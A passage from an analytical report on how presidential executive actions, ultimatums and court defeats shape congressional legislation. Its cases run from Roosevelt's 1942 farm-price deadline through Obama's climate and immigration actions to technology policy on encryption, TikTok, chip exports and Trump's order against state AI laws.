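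A court defeat can also lead a president to seek legislation from Congress. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the military commissions George W. Bush had created to try terrorism suspects were unlawful. Congress passed the Military Commissions Act within about three months, and Bush signed it in October. He needed a statute to hold the trials as he wanted, his party controlled both chambers, and few members wanted to seem soft on terrorism shortly before an election.

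In 1952, eight days after losing in *Youngstown*, Truman asked Congress for authority to seize the steel mills, and Congress refused. Trump did not need to ask Congress after losing the tariff case, because a 1974 law allows temporary tariffs for up to 150 days, after which Congress must approve an extension. A court defeat puts pressure on Congress only if the president badly wants the policy and has no other statute to rely on. A president who prefers light regulation could lose a case over mandatory AI testing and be content to let the testing end.

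An executive order can achieve much of its purpose before a court rules on it. A court can later order a refund or reinstatement, but it cannot restore the time lost. Trump's emergency tariffs stayed in force for about a year and raised more than $100 billion before the Supreme Court rejected them. Lawfare reported that the administration fired 600 Voice of America contractors while the plaintiffs were still asking the full D.C. Circuit to step in.

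Anthropic waited less than four weeks for its first injunction, but the delay still caused damage. Some agencies cut off access to Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Other developers could see how refusing the government might hurt them before they knew whether the government's actions were legal.

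While a case is pending, members of Congress who would rather not vote on a difficult subject can say that it is before the courts, and members who expect their side to win there have little reason to offer concessions. The D.C. Circuit took more than four months after oral argument to decide Anthropic's case, even though it had agreed to expedite it, and a rehearing could extend the dispute well into the next Congress.

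## Three attempts to press Congress on prices, climate and immigration

A president can try to press Congress to act by announcing what will happen if no bill passes. Franklin Roosevelt did this over food prices in 1942 and got the law he wanted. Barack Obama did it over greenhouse gases in 2009 and over immigration in 2012 and 2014, but did not get the law he wanted on either issue.

### Roosevelt's deadline on farm prices

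Roosevelt wanted Congress to let him hold down the price of food. In January 1942 Congress had authorized wartime price ceilings but protected farmers with a rule based on parity, the price at which a crop would buy a farmer as much as it had in 1909 to 1914. The government could not set a crop's ceiling below 110 percent of parity, and other clauses raised that limit to an average of 116 percent. In April Roosevelt asked Congress to lower the limit to about parity. Congress instead strengthened it in a funding bill that year, according to *Fighting Inflation*, a chapter of an official history of the war administration.

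On September 7, Roosevelt (1942), in *President Franklin D. Roosevelt Message to Congress*, gave members until October 1 to act. If they failed to act adequately, he wrote, "I shall accept the responsibility, and I will act." He claimed power under the Constitution and existing statutes to avert a disaster that would interfere with winning the war. He also recommended that Congress consider guaranteeing farmers a minimum price for a year or two.

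Roosevelt could have carried out the threat at once. White House and budget staff had drafted an executive order in August that would have let a new administrator cap farm prices at parity or the market price, whichever was higher, and his advisers urged him to sign it. The legal argument was weak because it relied on a March 1942 law about allocating scarce materials, which supposedly overrode the specific limit Congress had set on farm prices in January. Senator Walter George did not believe Roosevelt would set aside the law, and expected him to ask Congress to ratify any change, according to the Otago Daily Times' *President and Congress* (1942). But members of Congress had already seen Roosevelt give Britain destroyers in exchange for bases in 1940, despite statutes that restricted such transfers.

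Several members reacted angrily, and one thought the ultimatum was even worse than simply issuing the order. Committees in both chambers nevertheless sent bills to the floor within two weeks. The House passed its version by 284 to 96 on September 23 (Voteview, *Key Vote 77th Congress > House > Vote 147*). By then, farm-state members had added the cost of farm labor to the parity formula, despite a warning that Roosevelt would veto the bill (*Farm Bloc Victory*, a newspaper report from that day).

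If parity for a crop was $1.00, the 110 percent rule prevented a price ceiling below $1.10. Roosevelt wanted to be able to set the ceiling at $1.00, but the House formula would have raised the lowest allowed ceiling to about $1.12. The House was on course to meet his deadline with a bill that did little to hold down food prices.

The White House then considered vetoing the bill and issuing the August order. Senators who supported Roosevelt's program expected a veto and found a compromise that left the parity formula unchanged but required the president to give farm labor costs "adequate weighting" when setting ceilings. Another amendment would have written the controls into the statute and removed the president's discretion, but the Senate rejected it by 65 to 15 (Voteview's *77th Congress > Senate > Vote 166*). Roosevelt signed the Stabilization Act on October 2, and the next day issued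 a broad order on prices and wages that cited the act.

According to *Franklin D. Roosevelt, World War II, and the Reality of Constitutional Statesmanship* (2024), "the threat worked". The timing supports this. Congress had left Roosevelt's request unanswered for more than four months, and many members had gone home for the summer, but it finished the legislation 25 days after his message. The deadline explains Congress's speed better than the legislation's content, because the House bill became acceptable to Roosevelt only once a veto looked likely.

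The historian Andrew Elrod puts more weight on rising food prices and a bargain with farmers. He points out in *Full Employment without Inflation* that when Congress lowered the price ceilings, it also raised the government's guaranteed crop loans from 85 to 90 percent of parity. Time's *Byrnes v. Inflation*, written that week, described the wording on labor costs as the farm bloc's only concession. Roosevelt did get the powers he wanted, as Time said, but the loans were worth real money to farmers, and the order he had threatened would not have included them.

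The war also made members readier to cooperate. On September 17 Senate Republicans resolved that action on living costs was necessary and promised to help find a solution, according to the Congressional Record (1942). In a Gallup poll the month before, 71 percent approved of freezing wages, salaries and food costs.

Roosevelt's request for much heavier taxes, made in the same message, helps to separate the effect of his threat from the effect of the war, because he could not impose taxes by order. The public seemed just as willing to accept them, since 70 percent told Gallup that every family not on relief should pay substantially more. Congress passed a tax law in October, but it was expected to raise only about half of what he had requested. This comparison is only suggestive, since members may just dislike voting for taxes more than voting for price controls. But Congress clearly did not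 give Roosevelt everything he asked for during the war, and in 1944 it refused to pass a law letting him conscript workers for essential industries.

### Obama and the endangerment finding

Obama wanted a law that would cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The main bill, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020.

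His administration's leverage came from a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether those gases endanger public health or welfare. It proposed an "endangerment finding" in April 2009 and made it final on December 7. The finding gave the administration the authority and a legal duty to regulate, as the Center for American Progress' *Setting the Stage for EPA Regulation* explained.

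Officials said openly that they preferred a law, and warned that without one the "EPA is going to have to regulate in this area". Senator John Kerry said that opponents who let this happen "would later come running to Congress" for incentives they could get in a bill now. But Congress may not have been the main audience. Sources told the news service Greenwire that the administration had timed the final finding mostly to help it at the Copenhagen climate talks, according to Smart Climate Policy's *CO2 Endangerment Finding Aims to Push Congress on Climate Bill* (2009).

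The House passed Waxman-Markey by 219 to 212 on June 26, 2009, after the proposed finding but before the final one. Commentary quoted in Discover's *We Are Endangered* had predicted that the swing votes would be Democrats from coal and industrial states, who now faced a "starker choice" because regulation would follow if the bill failed. The bill would have lost if four supporters had switched sides, so the finding could have been decisive even if it changed very few votes. But the sponsors also won votes by giving away valuable emission permits, and there is no good evidence that the finding won the four votes the bill needed.

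Legal Planet's *Can EPA kick-start climate legislation?* (September 2009) reported that the bill's supporters hoped the threat of regulation would push the Senate to act. The majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010 because he did not have 60 votes, and the Senate never voted on a comparable bill.

The recession is an obvious alternative explanation for the bill's failure. In March 2009, before the EPA had proposed its finding, the Earth Institute's *Will the Economy Call the EPA's Bluff* predicted that the economy would dominate Congress's attention, and asked whether the agency would regulate if years passed without a law. Health care also took up much of the Senate's time, and Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in January 2010. In a 2013 study, the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the Republican Party's move to the right and environmental groups' reliance on deals with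 business instead of popular support.

Those explanations concern the support for a bill, but the threat was also weak. The Institute for Energy Research, which opposed the bill, called the threat's premise bogus because the Supreme Court had required the EPA to decide on endangerment whether or not Congress passed a bill. The EPA did have to make that decision, but Congress could still have limited the regulation that followed. MasterResource, a blog that also opposed the bill, noted that Waxman-Markey would have ruled out regulating greenhouse gases under one of the Clean Air Act's main programs. Companies therefore had something to gain from the bill, and the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, was puzzled that the US Chamber of Commerce had stonewalled it.

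The Chamber's behavior makes more sense if it expected to defeat both the law and the regulation. Opponents in Congress tried to defeat both. An amendment to deny the EPA money for regulations based on the finding failed 5 to 9, according to Earthjustice's *EPA Wins First Round Over Endangerment Finding*. Senator Lisa Murkowski led an effort to nullify the finding, which Earthjustice attacked in *Sabotage in Senate Over Climate Change*. Her resolution lost 53 to 47 in June 2010, with six Democrats voting for it.

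The Obama administration did regulate, setting emission standards for cars in 2010, requiring permits for large industrial sources from 2011 and issuing the Clean Power Plan for power plants in 2015. But the Supreme Court suspended the power plant rule in 2016, before companies had to comply, and later rejected its approach in *West Virginia v. EPA*. In February 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the endangerment finding itself. Car companies had to change what they built in the meantime, but opponents who expected the power plant rule never to take effect were right.

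### Obama and deferred action

On immigration, Obama first wanted the DREAM Act, which would have offered permanent legal status to many people brought to the country illegally as children. It passed the House in December 2010 but fell five votes short of ending a filibuster in the Senate. He later sought a much broader bill that included a path to citizenship for most unauthorized immigrants.

In June 2012 Obama's administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). People who qualified could apply for renewable two-year protection from deportation and for permission to work. "Precisely because this is temporary, Congress needs to act," Obama said, adding that there was still time to pass the DREAM Act that year.

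Congress did not pass it, and DACA seems to have stopped one attempt at a compromise. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, was working on a narrower bill for the same group when DACA was announced. He shelved it within days, saying that others would now ask why Congress needed to do anything before the election. This is unusually direct evidence that executive action can substitute for legislation, although Rubio had not introduced a bill and might not have found enough Republican votes for one.

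A year later, the Senate passed a broad immigration bill by 68 to 32, with 14 Republicans in favor. The 2012 election explains the Republican support better than DACA does. Mitt Romney had done badly with Hispanic voters, and the Republican Party's review of its defeat recommended immigration reform. House Republicans never brought the bill to a vote. In February 2014 Speaker John Boehner cited "widespread doubt" that Obama would enforce whatever Congress passed. Critics used DACA, among other actions, to justify that doubt, but many House Republicans opposed a path to citizenship in any case, and feared primary challengers who would accuse them of supporting amnesty.

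After Boehner told him there would be no vote that year, Obama announced a larger program in November 2014. It would have given similar protection to about four million parents of citizens and permanent residents. His answer to members of Congress who questioned his authority was "Pass a bill." Instead, the House voted in January 2015 to cut off funding for both programs. Senate Democrats blocked the measure, and Congress eventually funded the Department of Homeland Security without the restriction.

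Congress could not stop the 2014 program, but Texas and 25 other states sued, and a federal judge blocked it in February 2015, before anyone could apply. Texas could sue because it would have had to spend money on driver's licences for people in the program. The Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in June 2016, which left the program blocked.

DACA lasted much longer. Early challengers could not show that it harmed them, and by 2017 it had protected about 800,000 people. That September, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would end DACA but gave Congress six months to replace it. This time the deadline put pressure on the program's supporters. In January 2018 a judge ordered the government to keep accepting renewals, which removed most of the urgency. The following month, the most popular bill in the Senate got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the administration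 had not properly justified ending DACA. In January 2025 an appeals court held much of the program unlawful but let existing recipients keep renewing while the case continued.

### Why Roosevelt's threat may have worked better

| | Food prices, 1942 | Climate, 2009–10 | Immigration, 2012–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 1 | None | None |
| Credibility of the fallback | Order drafted, but on weak legal grounds | Legal duty to regulate, but slow and open to challenge | DACA already running; courts blocked the 2014 program |
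| Shared emergency | World war | Recession, which drew attention away from the bill | None |
| Opponents' likely preference | A law with better crop loans over the order | Fighting the regulation over accepting a cap | A temporary program over permanent legal status |
| Law passed | Yes | No | No |

Roosevelt's threat was more credible because he could act within days and could expect judges to hesitate before stopping him during a war. The EPA needed years to write its rules, which gave opponents time to sue and to win elections. Legal strength doesn't explain the difference in outcomes, since Roosevelt's planned order contradicted a statute, while the EPA was following a Supreme Court decision. Trump's deadline on DACA produced no law, so a deadline alone is evidently not enough.

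The opponents' preferences fit the bargaining models well. Farm-state members were going to lose the 110 percent rule with or without a bill, but a bill let them get something in return. Many Republicans who opposed legal status for unauthorized immigrants had good reason to prefer Obama's programs, which a court or a new president might end, to a statute granting permanent status, which would have been much harder to undo. These preferences are partly inferred from what each side did, so they are not independent proof that the models are right.

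Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the one success combined a deadline, a fallback the president could impose quickly, a war, and opponents who stood to gain from a bill. The cases are also famous ones, chosen because the presidents made their threats in public and the records are good, and unrecorded threats may have turned out differently. The 1942 case shows that an ultimatum can be followed quickly by the law a president wants, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen in peacetime.

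## The record in technology policy

Presidents have often acted alone on computing and communications since the 1990s, sometimes under the same statutes they now use for frontier AI. Congress later passed a law on the same subject in four of six well-documented cases, but in three of those four, members of Congress had been working on a bill before the president acted.

### Encryption rules and a bill that never passed

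In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. No law required anyone to use the chip. The administration relied on its power to set standards for federal agencies and to buy equipment, hoping that government orders would make Clipper the commercial norm. Few private customers wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could encrypt calls with the chip while defeating the government's access.

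Export controls gave Clinton more leverage. The government classed strong encryption as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act and generally let companies export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Many companies did not want to maintain a weaker version for foreign customers, so the export rules also affected what they sold at home. In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient control list by executive order. His administration then offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build products that let the government recover keys. Breaking a 56-bit key takes up to 65,536 times as many guesses as breaking a 40-bit key.

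Software companies wanted Congress to overrule these policies. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Republican, first introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act in 1996. It would have freed exports of widely available encryption and stopped the government from requiring people to hand over keys. By 1999 the bill had more than 250 cosponsors, a majority of the House but too few to override a veto. That September the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a one-time technical review. This was close to what SAFE would have required. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and SAFE never reached the House floor.

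Here Congress pressured the president with the SAFE bill. By giving way, Clinton satisfied most of the bill's supporters and kept the power to tighten the rules later, which a statute would have taken from him. The bill was one of several pressures on him. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on source code violated the First Amendment.

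### The cybersecurity order of 2013

In 2012 Barack Obama backed a Senate bill on the security of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it even after its sponsors had made the standards voluntary, and supporters twice failed to end a filibuster. In February 2013 Obama signed Executive Order 13636 to do what he could without a law. He told agencies to share more information about threats with companies, and gave NIST a year to write a voluntary security framework with industry, which NIST published on time.

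Senators Jay Rockefeller and John Thune introduced a bill in July 2013 to give NIST a lasting mandate for this work. Congress passed it as a standalone bill, the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, in December 2014. The act kept the standards voluntary and barred regulators from using information that companies gave NIST in the process to regulate those companies. Of the six cases, this one best supports the idea that an order can lead to codification, because the sponsors wrote their bill after the order and members could look at a finished framework before the final vote.

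Companies also feared that sharing information about attacks would expose them to lawsuits, and only Congress could give them immunity. Congress granted it in the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which passed as part of a year-end spending bill. Obama's order deserves less credit for this law, because the House had already passed an information-sharing bill in April 2012. Breaches at Sony Pictures and the government's personnel office had also alarmed members. Congress granted the immunity for ten years and then missed the deadline to renew it, so it lapsed for six weeks in the fall of 2025.

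Obama's cybersecurity order may have substituted for the stricter law he first wanted. Congress did not return to general security standards for infrastructure companies, and it did not require them to report serious incidents until 2022, after a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline. But mandatory standards would have had little chance in a Republican House even without the order.

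### Quantum-safe cryptography

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects government data. On May 4, 2022, Joe Biden signed a memorandum, NSM-10, that directed federal agencies to list the systems at risk and set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. He had clear authority to do this because he was instructing his own agencies. That December he signed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which made the inventories a legal requirement for civilian agencies and required the White House budget office to plan their move to quantum-safe methods. The act left out the 2035 goal and national security systems. It also required an estimate of the cost of the move, which the White House put at $7.1 billion over ten years.

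*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026) cites this sequence as a precedent for turning executive action on AI into law. The dates make it a weak precedent. Representatives Ro Khanna, Nancy Mace and Gerry Connolly introduced their bill in April 2022, about two weeks before Biden signed the memorandum. Congress passed the law before agencies had submitted their first inventories, so members had no results to judge.

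The memorandum did show that the White House would support the bill. The bill also gave almost nobody a reason to oppose it, because it put duties only on federal agencies, and companies that sold the new encryption stood to gain. The House passed it almost unanimously.

### TikTok

In August 2020 Donald Trump signed two orders against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. One used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law he would later use for tariffs, to ban transactions with the app. The other ordered ByteDance to sell its US business under a section of the Defense Production Act that covers foreign takeovers of American companies.

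Federal judges blocked the ban before it took effect. The 1977 act does not let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of "informational materials", and the judges thought TikTok's videos probably fell under those exceptions. In June 2021, Biden revoked the order imposing the ban. He left the divestiture order in place but did not enforce it while his officials negotiated with TikTok over how to protect American users' data. They eventually decided the company's proposals were not enough.

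Congress then provided the legal authority that Trump had lacked. In April 2024 it attached a divestiture law to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which Biden signed. The law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that continued to support TikTok after January 19, 2025 if it had not been sold. The law had the same aim as the 2020 orders but a firmer legal basis, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline.

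The orders contributed little to the law's passage. They had set up no program for Congress to codify, and the vote came nearly four years later, after a change of president and further intelligence briefings. The court cases over the orders did show that existing statutes were too weak to support a ban, which was useful information for members who wanted one.

The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump, who had changed his mind about TikTok, returned to office and used a series of orders to keep the Justice Department from enforcing the law for about a year. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that ByteDance signed binding agreements in December 2025. A consortium led by Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX would take 45 percent of a new company, in a deal that valued the US business at about $14 billion.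 ByteDance would keep 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit.

Even a statute can go unenforced if the president dislikes it. The TikTok law left enforcement to the attorney general, who serves the president. Members of Congress who want binding rules for frontier AI therefore have reason to care who may enforce them.

### Outbound investment

The US government has long reviewed foreign investment in American companies, but until recently it had no general program for American investment abroad. In August 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14105 under the 1977 emergency powers act, directing the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's rule, which took effect in January 2025, banned some investments and required investors to report others.

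Congress was already interested in the subject before Biden signed his order. Senators had introduced a bill in 2021, and two weeks before the order, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a reporting requirement to its defense bill. Negotiators dropped the provision from the final version that December, possibly because the order had reduced the urgency. But Patrick McHenry, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, objected to the approach and preferred sanctions on named companies, which is enough to explain the delay. A second attempt failed in December 2024 when a year-end spending deal collapsed.

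The third attempt succeeded in December 2025, when Congress put the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) describes the act as codifying and expanding the existing program. The act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered. It also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered and let the Treasury add others after consulting congressional committees, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The Treasury has already proposed adding biotechnology.

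Congress kept much of the program's structure. The proposed rule, US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reuses the program's existing definitions where the statute permits and keeps the division between banned and reportable deals. It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many purely financial ones, such as stock purchases. But some of its restrictions are much broader. The current ban covers AI built for certain military or intelligence uses, or trained with more than a set amount of computing. The proposed ban would cover investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the breadth of the prohibitions uncharacteristic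 of an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety but kept Executive Order 14105. Both parties wanted to be tough on China, and Trump had not promised his supporters that he would revoke the order. By the time Congress passed the COINS Act, investors had been complying with the Treasury's rule for almost a year. They had already paid to set up compliance systems, so fighting a statute would not have spared them that cost, although they could still object to its wider scope.

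### Advanced chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, using its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed weaker ones that fell just below the limits. The Biden administration restricted those as well in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Most members of both parties approved of the policy, but Congress did not write it into law, so a later president could loosen the controls without asking Congress. In this case executive action seems to have substituted for legislation.

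*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) recounts that the Trump administration banned sales of H20 chips to China in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. In December it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that China would otherwise build up its own chip industry. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The rule capped shipments to China at half of each chip's US sales, which would still allow nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

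Members of Congress had already tried to limit these sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, said in an announcement carried by WBIW (*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026) that the January rule had incorporated the bill's core principles. Banks has an interest in claiming this, but the rule's cap does tie exports to domestic sales. If he is right, the bill influenced the executive without becoming law, much as SAFE had in 1999.

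The next attempt, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was more ambitious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. The bill would have canceled existing licences for H200 sales to China and required Commerce to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving new ones, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. It would have prohibited licences for chips more powerful than the H200.

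These procedures would give Congress very different amounts of power. A resolution to block an H200 sale would be subject to a veto, so a president with the support of 34 senators could go ahead with the sale. The procedure comes from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s without stopping a sale. Khawam argues that Congress has most of its influence earlier, when the State Department privately shows planned arms sales to committee leaders. The department usually waits if one of them objects. An administration that opposed the chip law might not do the same for chip sales. The ban on more powerful chips would hold without such cooperation or another vote, since a president who wanted to sell them would generally have to persuade Congress to change the law.

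This kind of ban has a precedent. Clinton had moved export control of commercial satellites from the State Department to the more permissive Commerce Department. Congress, worried about technology reaching China, moved it back in the defense act for fiscal 1999. Congress did not return discretion over satellites to the president until 2013, by which time American manufacturers had long complained of losing customers. Khawam raises the same concern about chips, because a statutory ban can outlast the reasons for it.

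By July 2026 senators planned to add AI OVERWATCH and two related bills to their defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Banks now presented his bill, AI OVERWATCH, as support for the president. It would affirm Trump's ban on selling China the most advanced chips, extend the ban for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to certify that sales of less advanced chips met several conditions. His list of the bill's key provisions did not include a power for Congress to block sales.

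The bill would partly codify Trump's own policy, since he had kept the most advanced chips off the market in China. It would also reassert Congress's control, because a president who can lift a ban at will can trade it away in talks with Beijing, and this version would prevent that for 18 months. Calling the bill codification presumably made it easier for Republicans to support.

In November, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a woman US authorities suspect of spying for China. Lawmakers told Reuters that this made the chip measures more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips reaching China that the "door must be slammed shut".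 Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

The scandal cannot explain why the bills exist, since a committee had approved one in January. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reported that White House officials were also giving congressional staff feedback on the measures in late October. Trump's decision to loosen the controls better explains the bills, while the scandal better explains their momentum in November.

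The defense bill gives Congress leverage because Trump wants the spending it authorizes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures a chance of passing as high as 65 percent and expected both sides to make concessions.

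West's argument may be too strong. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. A president can also get an unwelcome provision removed before the final vote, as the White House did with the GAIN AI Act. In early December, Congress still had not enacted any of the chip measures.

### Working programs and must-pass bills

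These cases suggest that Congress codifies an executive action when the action has built a working program and a must-pass bill is available to carry it. The annual defense bill is the usual example, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

| Case | Route | Years from action to law | Vehicle | Did industry want a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (1993) | None; a bill pressed the president to retreat | No law | None | Yes, to free exports |
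| Cybersecurity (2013) | Codification | 1.8 for the NIST mandate; 2.8 for immunity | Separate bill; then a spending bill | Yes, for immunity, but not for mandatory standards |
| Quantum-safe cryptography (2022) | Codification | 0.6 | Separate bill | Sellers stood to gain; others had little at stake |
| TikTok (2020) | None; a new law revived the aim of failed orders | 3.7 | Foreign aid package | TikTok fought it |
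| Outbound investment (2023) | Codification | 2.4 | Defense act | Divided; many investors wanted narrow, clear rules |
| Advanced chips (2022) | Substitution, then attempted reassertion | No law after 4.2 | Pending defense bill | Nvidia opposed limits; Anthropic supported them |

Only outbound investment fits the rule completely. The NIST framework was a working program, but Congress codified it in a separate bill. The quantum law had neither a tested program nor a must-pass bill. The TikTok law passed in a must-pass package, but the earlier orders had not created a program. The GAIN AI Act, which dealt with chips, had a suitable bill in 2025 and still failed, so a suitable bill is not enough.

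The strength of the opposition explains these cases better. Congress could pass the NIST and quantum laws as standalone bills because they imposed no duties on private companies and so drew little strong opposition. The laws on TikTok and outbound investment restricted private business, and both had to pass as part of bills that their opponents could not easily block. A working program may help by reducing opposition, as it probably did among investors. But an executive order that creates a popular voluntary program does more to help pass a law establishing that program than to help pass one that imposes requirements.

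The AI Safety Institute is another reason not to rely on the rule. In December 2024 the program was operating and popular, and Congress was finishing a defense bill, but Congress still did not codify the institute.

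## The order against state AI laws and the search for federal preemption

In 2025 Donald Trump wanted to override state AI laws, which he could not do without Congress. That December, after Congress had rejected the idea twice that year, he signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would do so. That instruction makes it the clearest case of an AI order meant to produce a statute.

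### Two failures in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says the moratorium would have overridden every state law specific to AI and put "essentially nothing" in its place. Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for extra federal broadband money. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium.

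Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted some state laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, telling the Senate that states had passed the protections that Congress had not. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

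The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, presumably because the deal had collapsed and supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded defeat. But this bill was the easiest way to get preemption through the Senate, because it needed only a simple majority.

Republican leaders next tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. By late November a draft of Trump's order had leaked, and Matsui (2025) and other Democrats wrote to oppose both the draft and the defense bill provision. Thirty-six attorneys general of both parties wrote a similar letter, according to the California Attorney General's Office announcement *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Republican leaders urged Trump to delay the order while they worked on the bill, according to a news story reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025).

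On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators left preemption out of the final text, although members of Congress knew roughly what Trump would do if they refused to include it. He signed the order four days after negotiators released the text.

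### What Trump ordered and what agencies did

In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump presented his measures as a stopgap until Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard". He gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. She created it on January 9, 2026, with the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force exposed states to expensive lawsuits but did not displace any state law. The Justice Department would still have to sue and win, as JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* pointed out.

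LawAI, a legal research institute, identified two arguments that the order suggests for those lawsuits. One is that a state law places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The other is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, but there were almost no federal regulations on frontier AI.

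Several other provisions depended on the Commerce Department. It had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs or require developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category could have included California's frontier AI law, which requires developers to publish safety documents. Commerce had not published the list by late April, according to *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026).

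Commerce also had to issue a notice denying some broadband money to states with listed laws, but it missed that deadline too. The notice was to cover the money left after paying to build the networks, roughly half of a $42 billion program. This provision was the most likely to worry senators from rural states. A state could also have argued that Trump was imposing by notice much the same condition that the Senate had removed from the budget bill, which would put his claim to authority near the bottom of Justice Jackson's scale of presidential power.

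Trump told other agencies to consider placing similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it received the money. As of mid-June, the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

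The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This was the agency proceeding that most directly threatened state frontier laws, which are largely about disclosure. But the FCC's 90 days would begin only when Commerce published its list, so Commerce's missed deadline also delayed the FCC. The FCC would also have struggled to show that Congress had given it power over AI models, since its job is to regulate communications.

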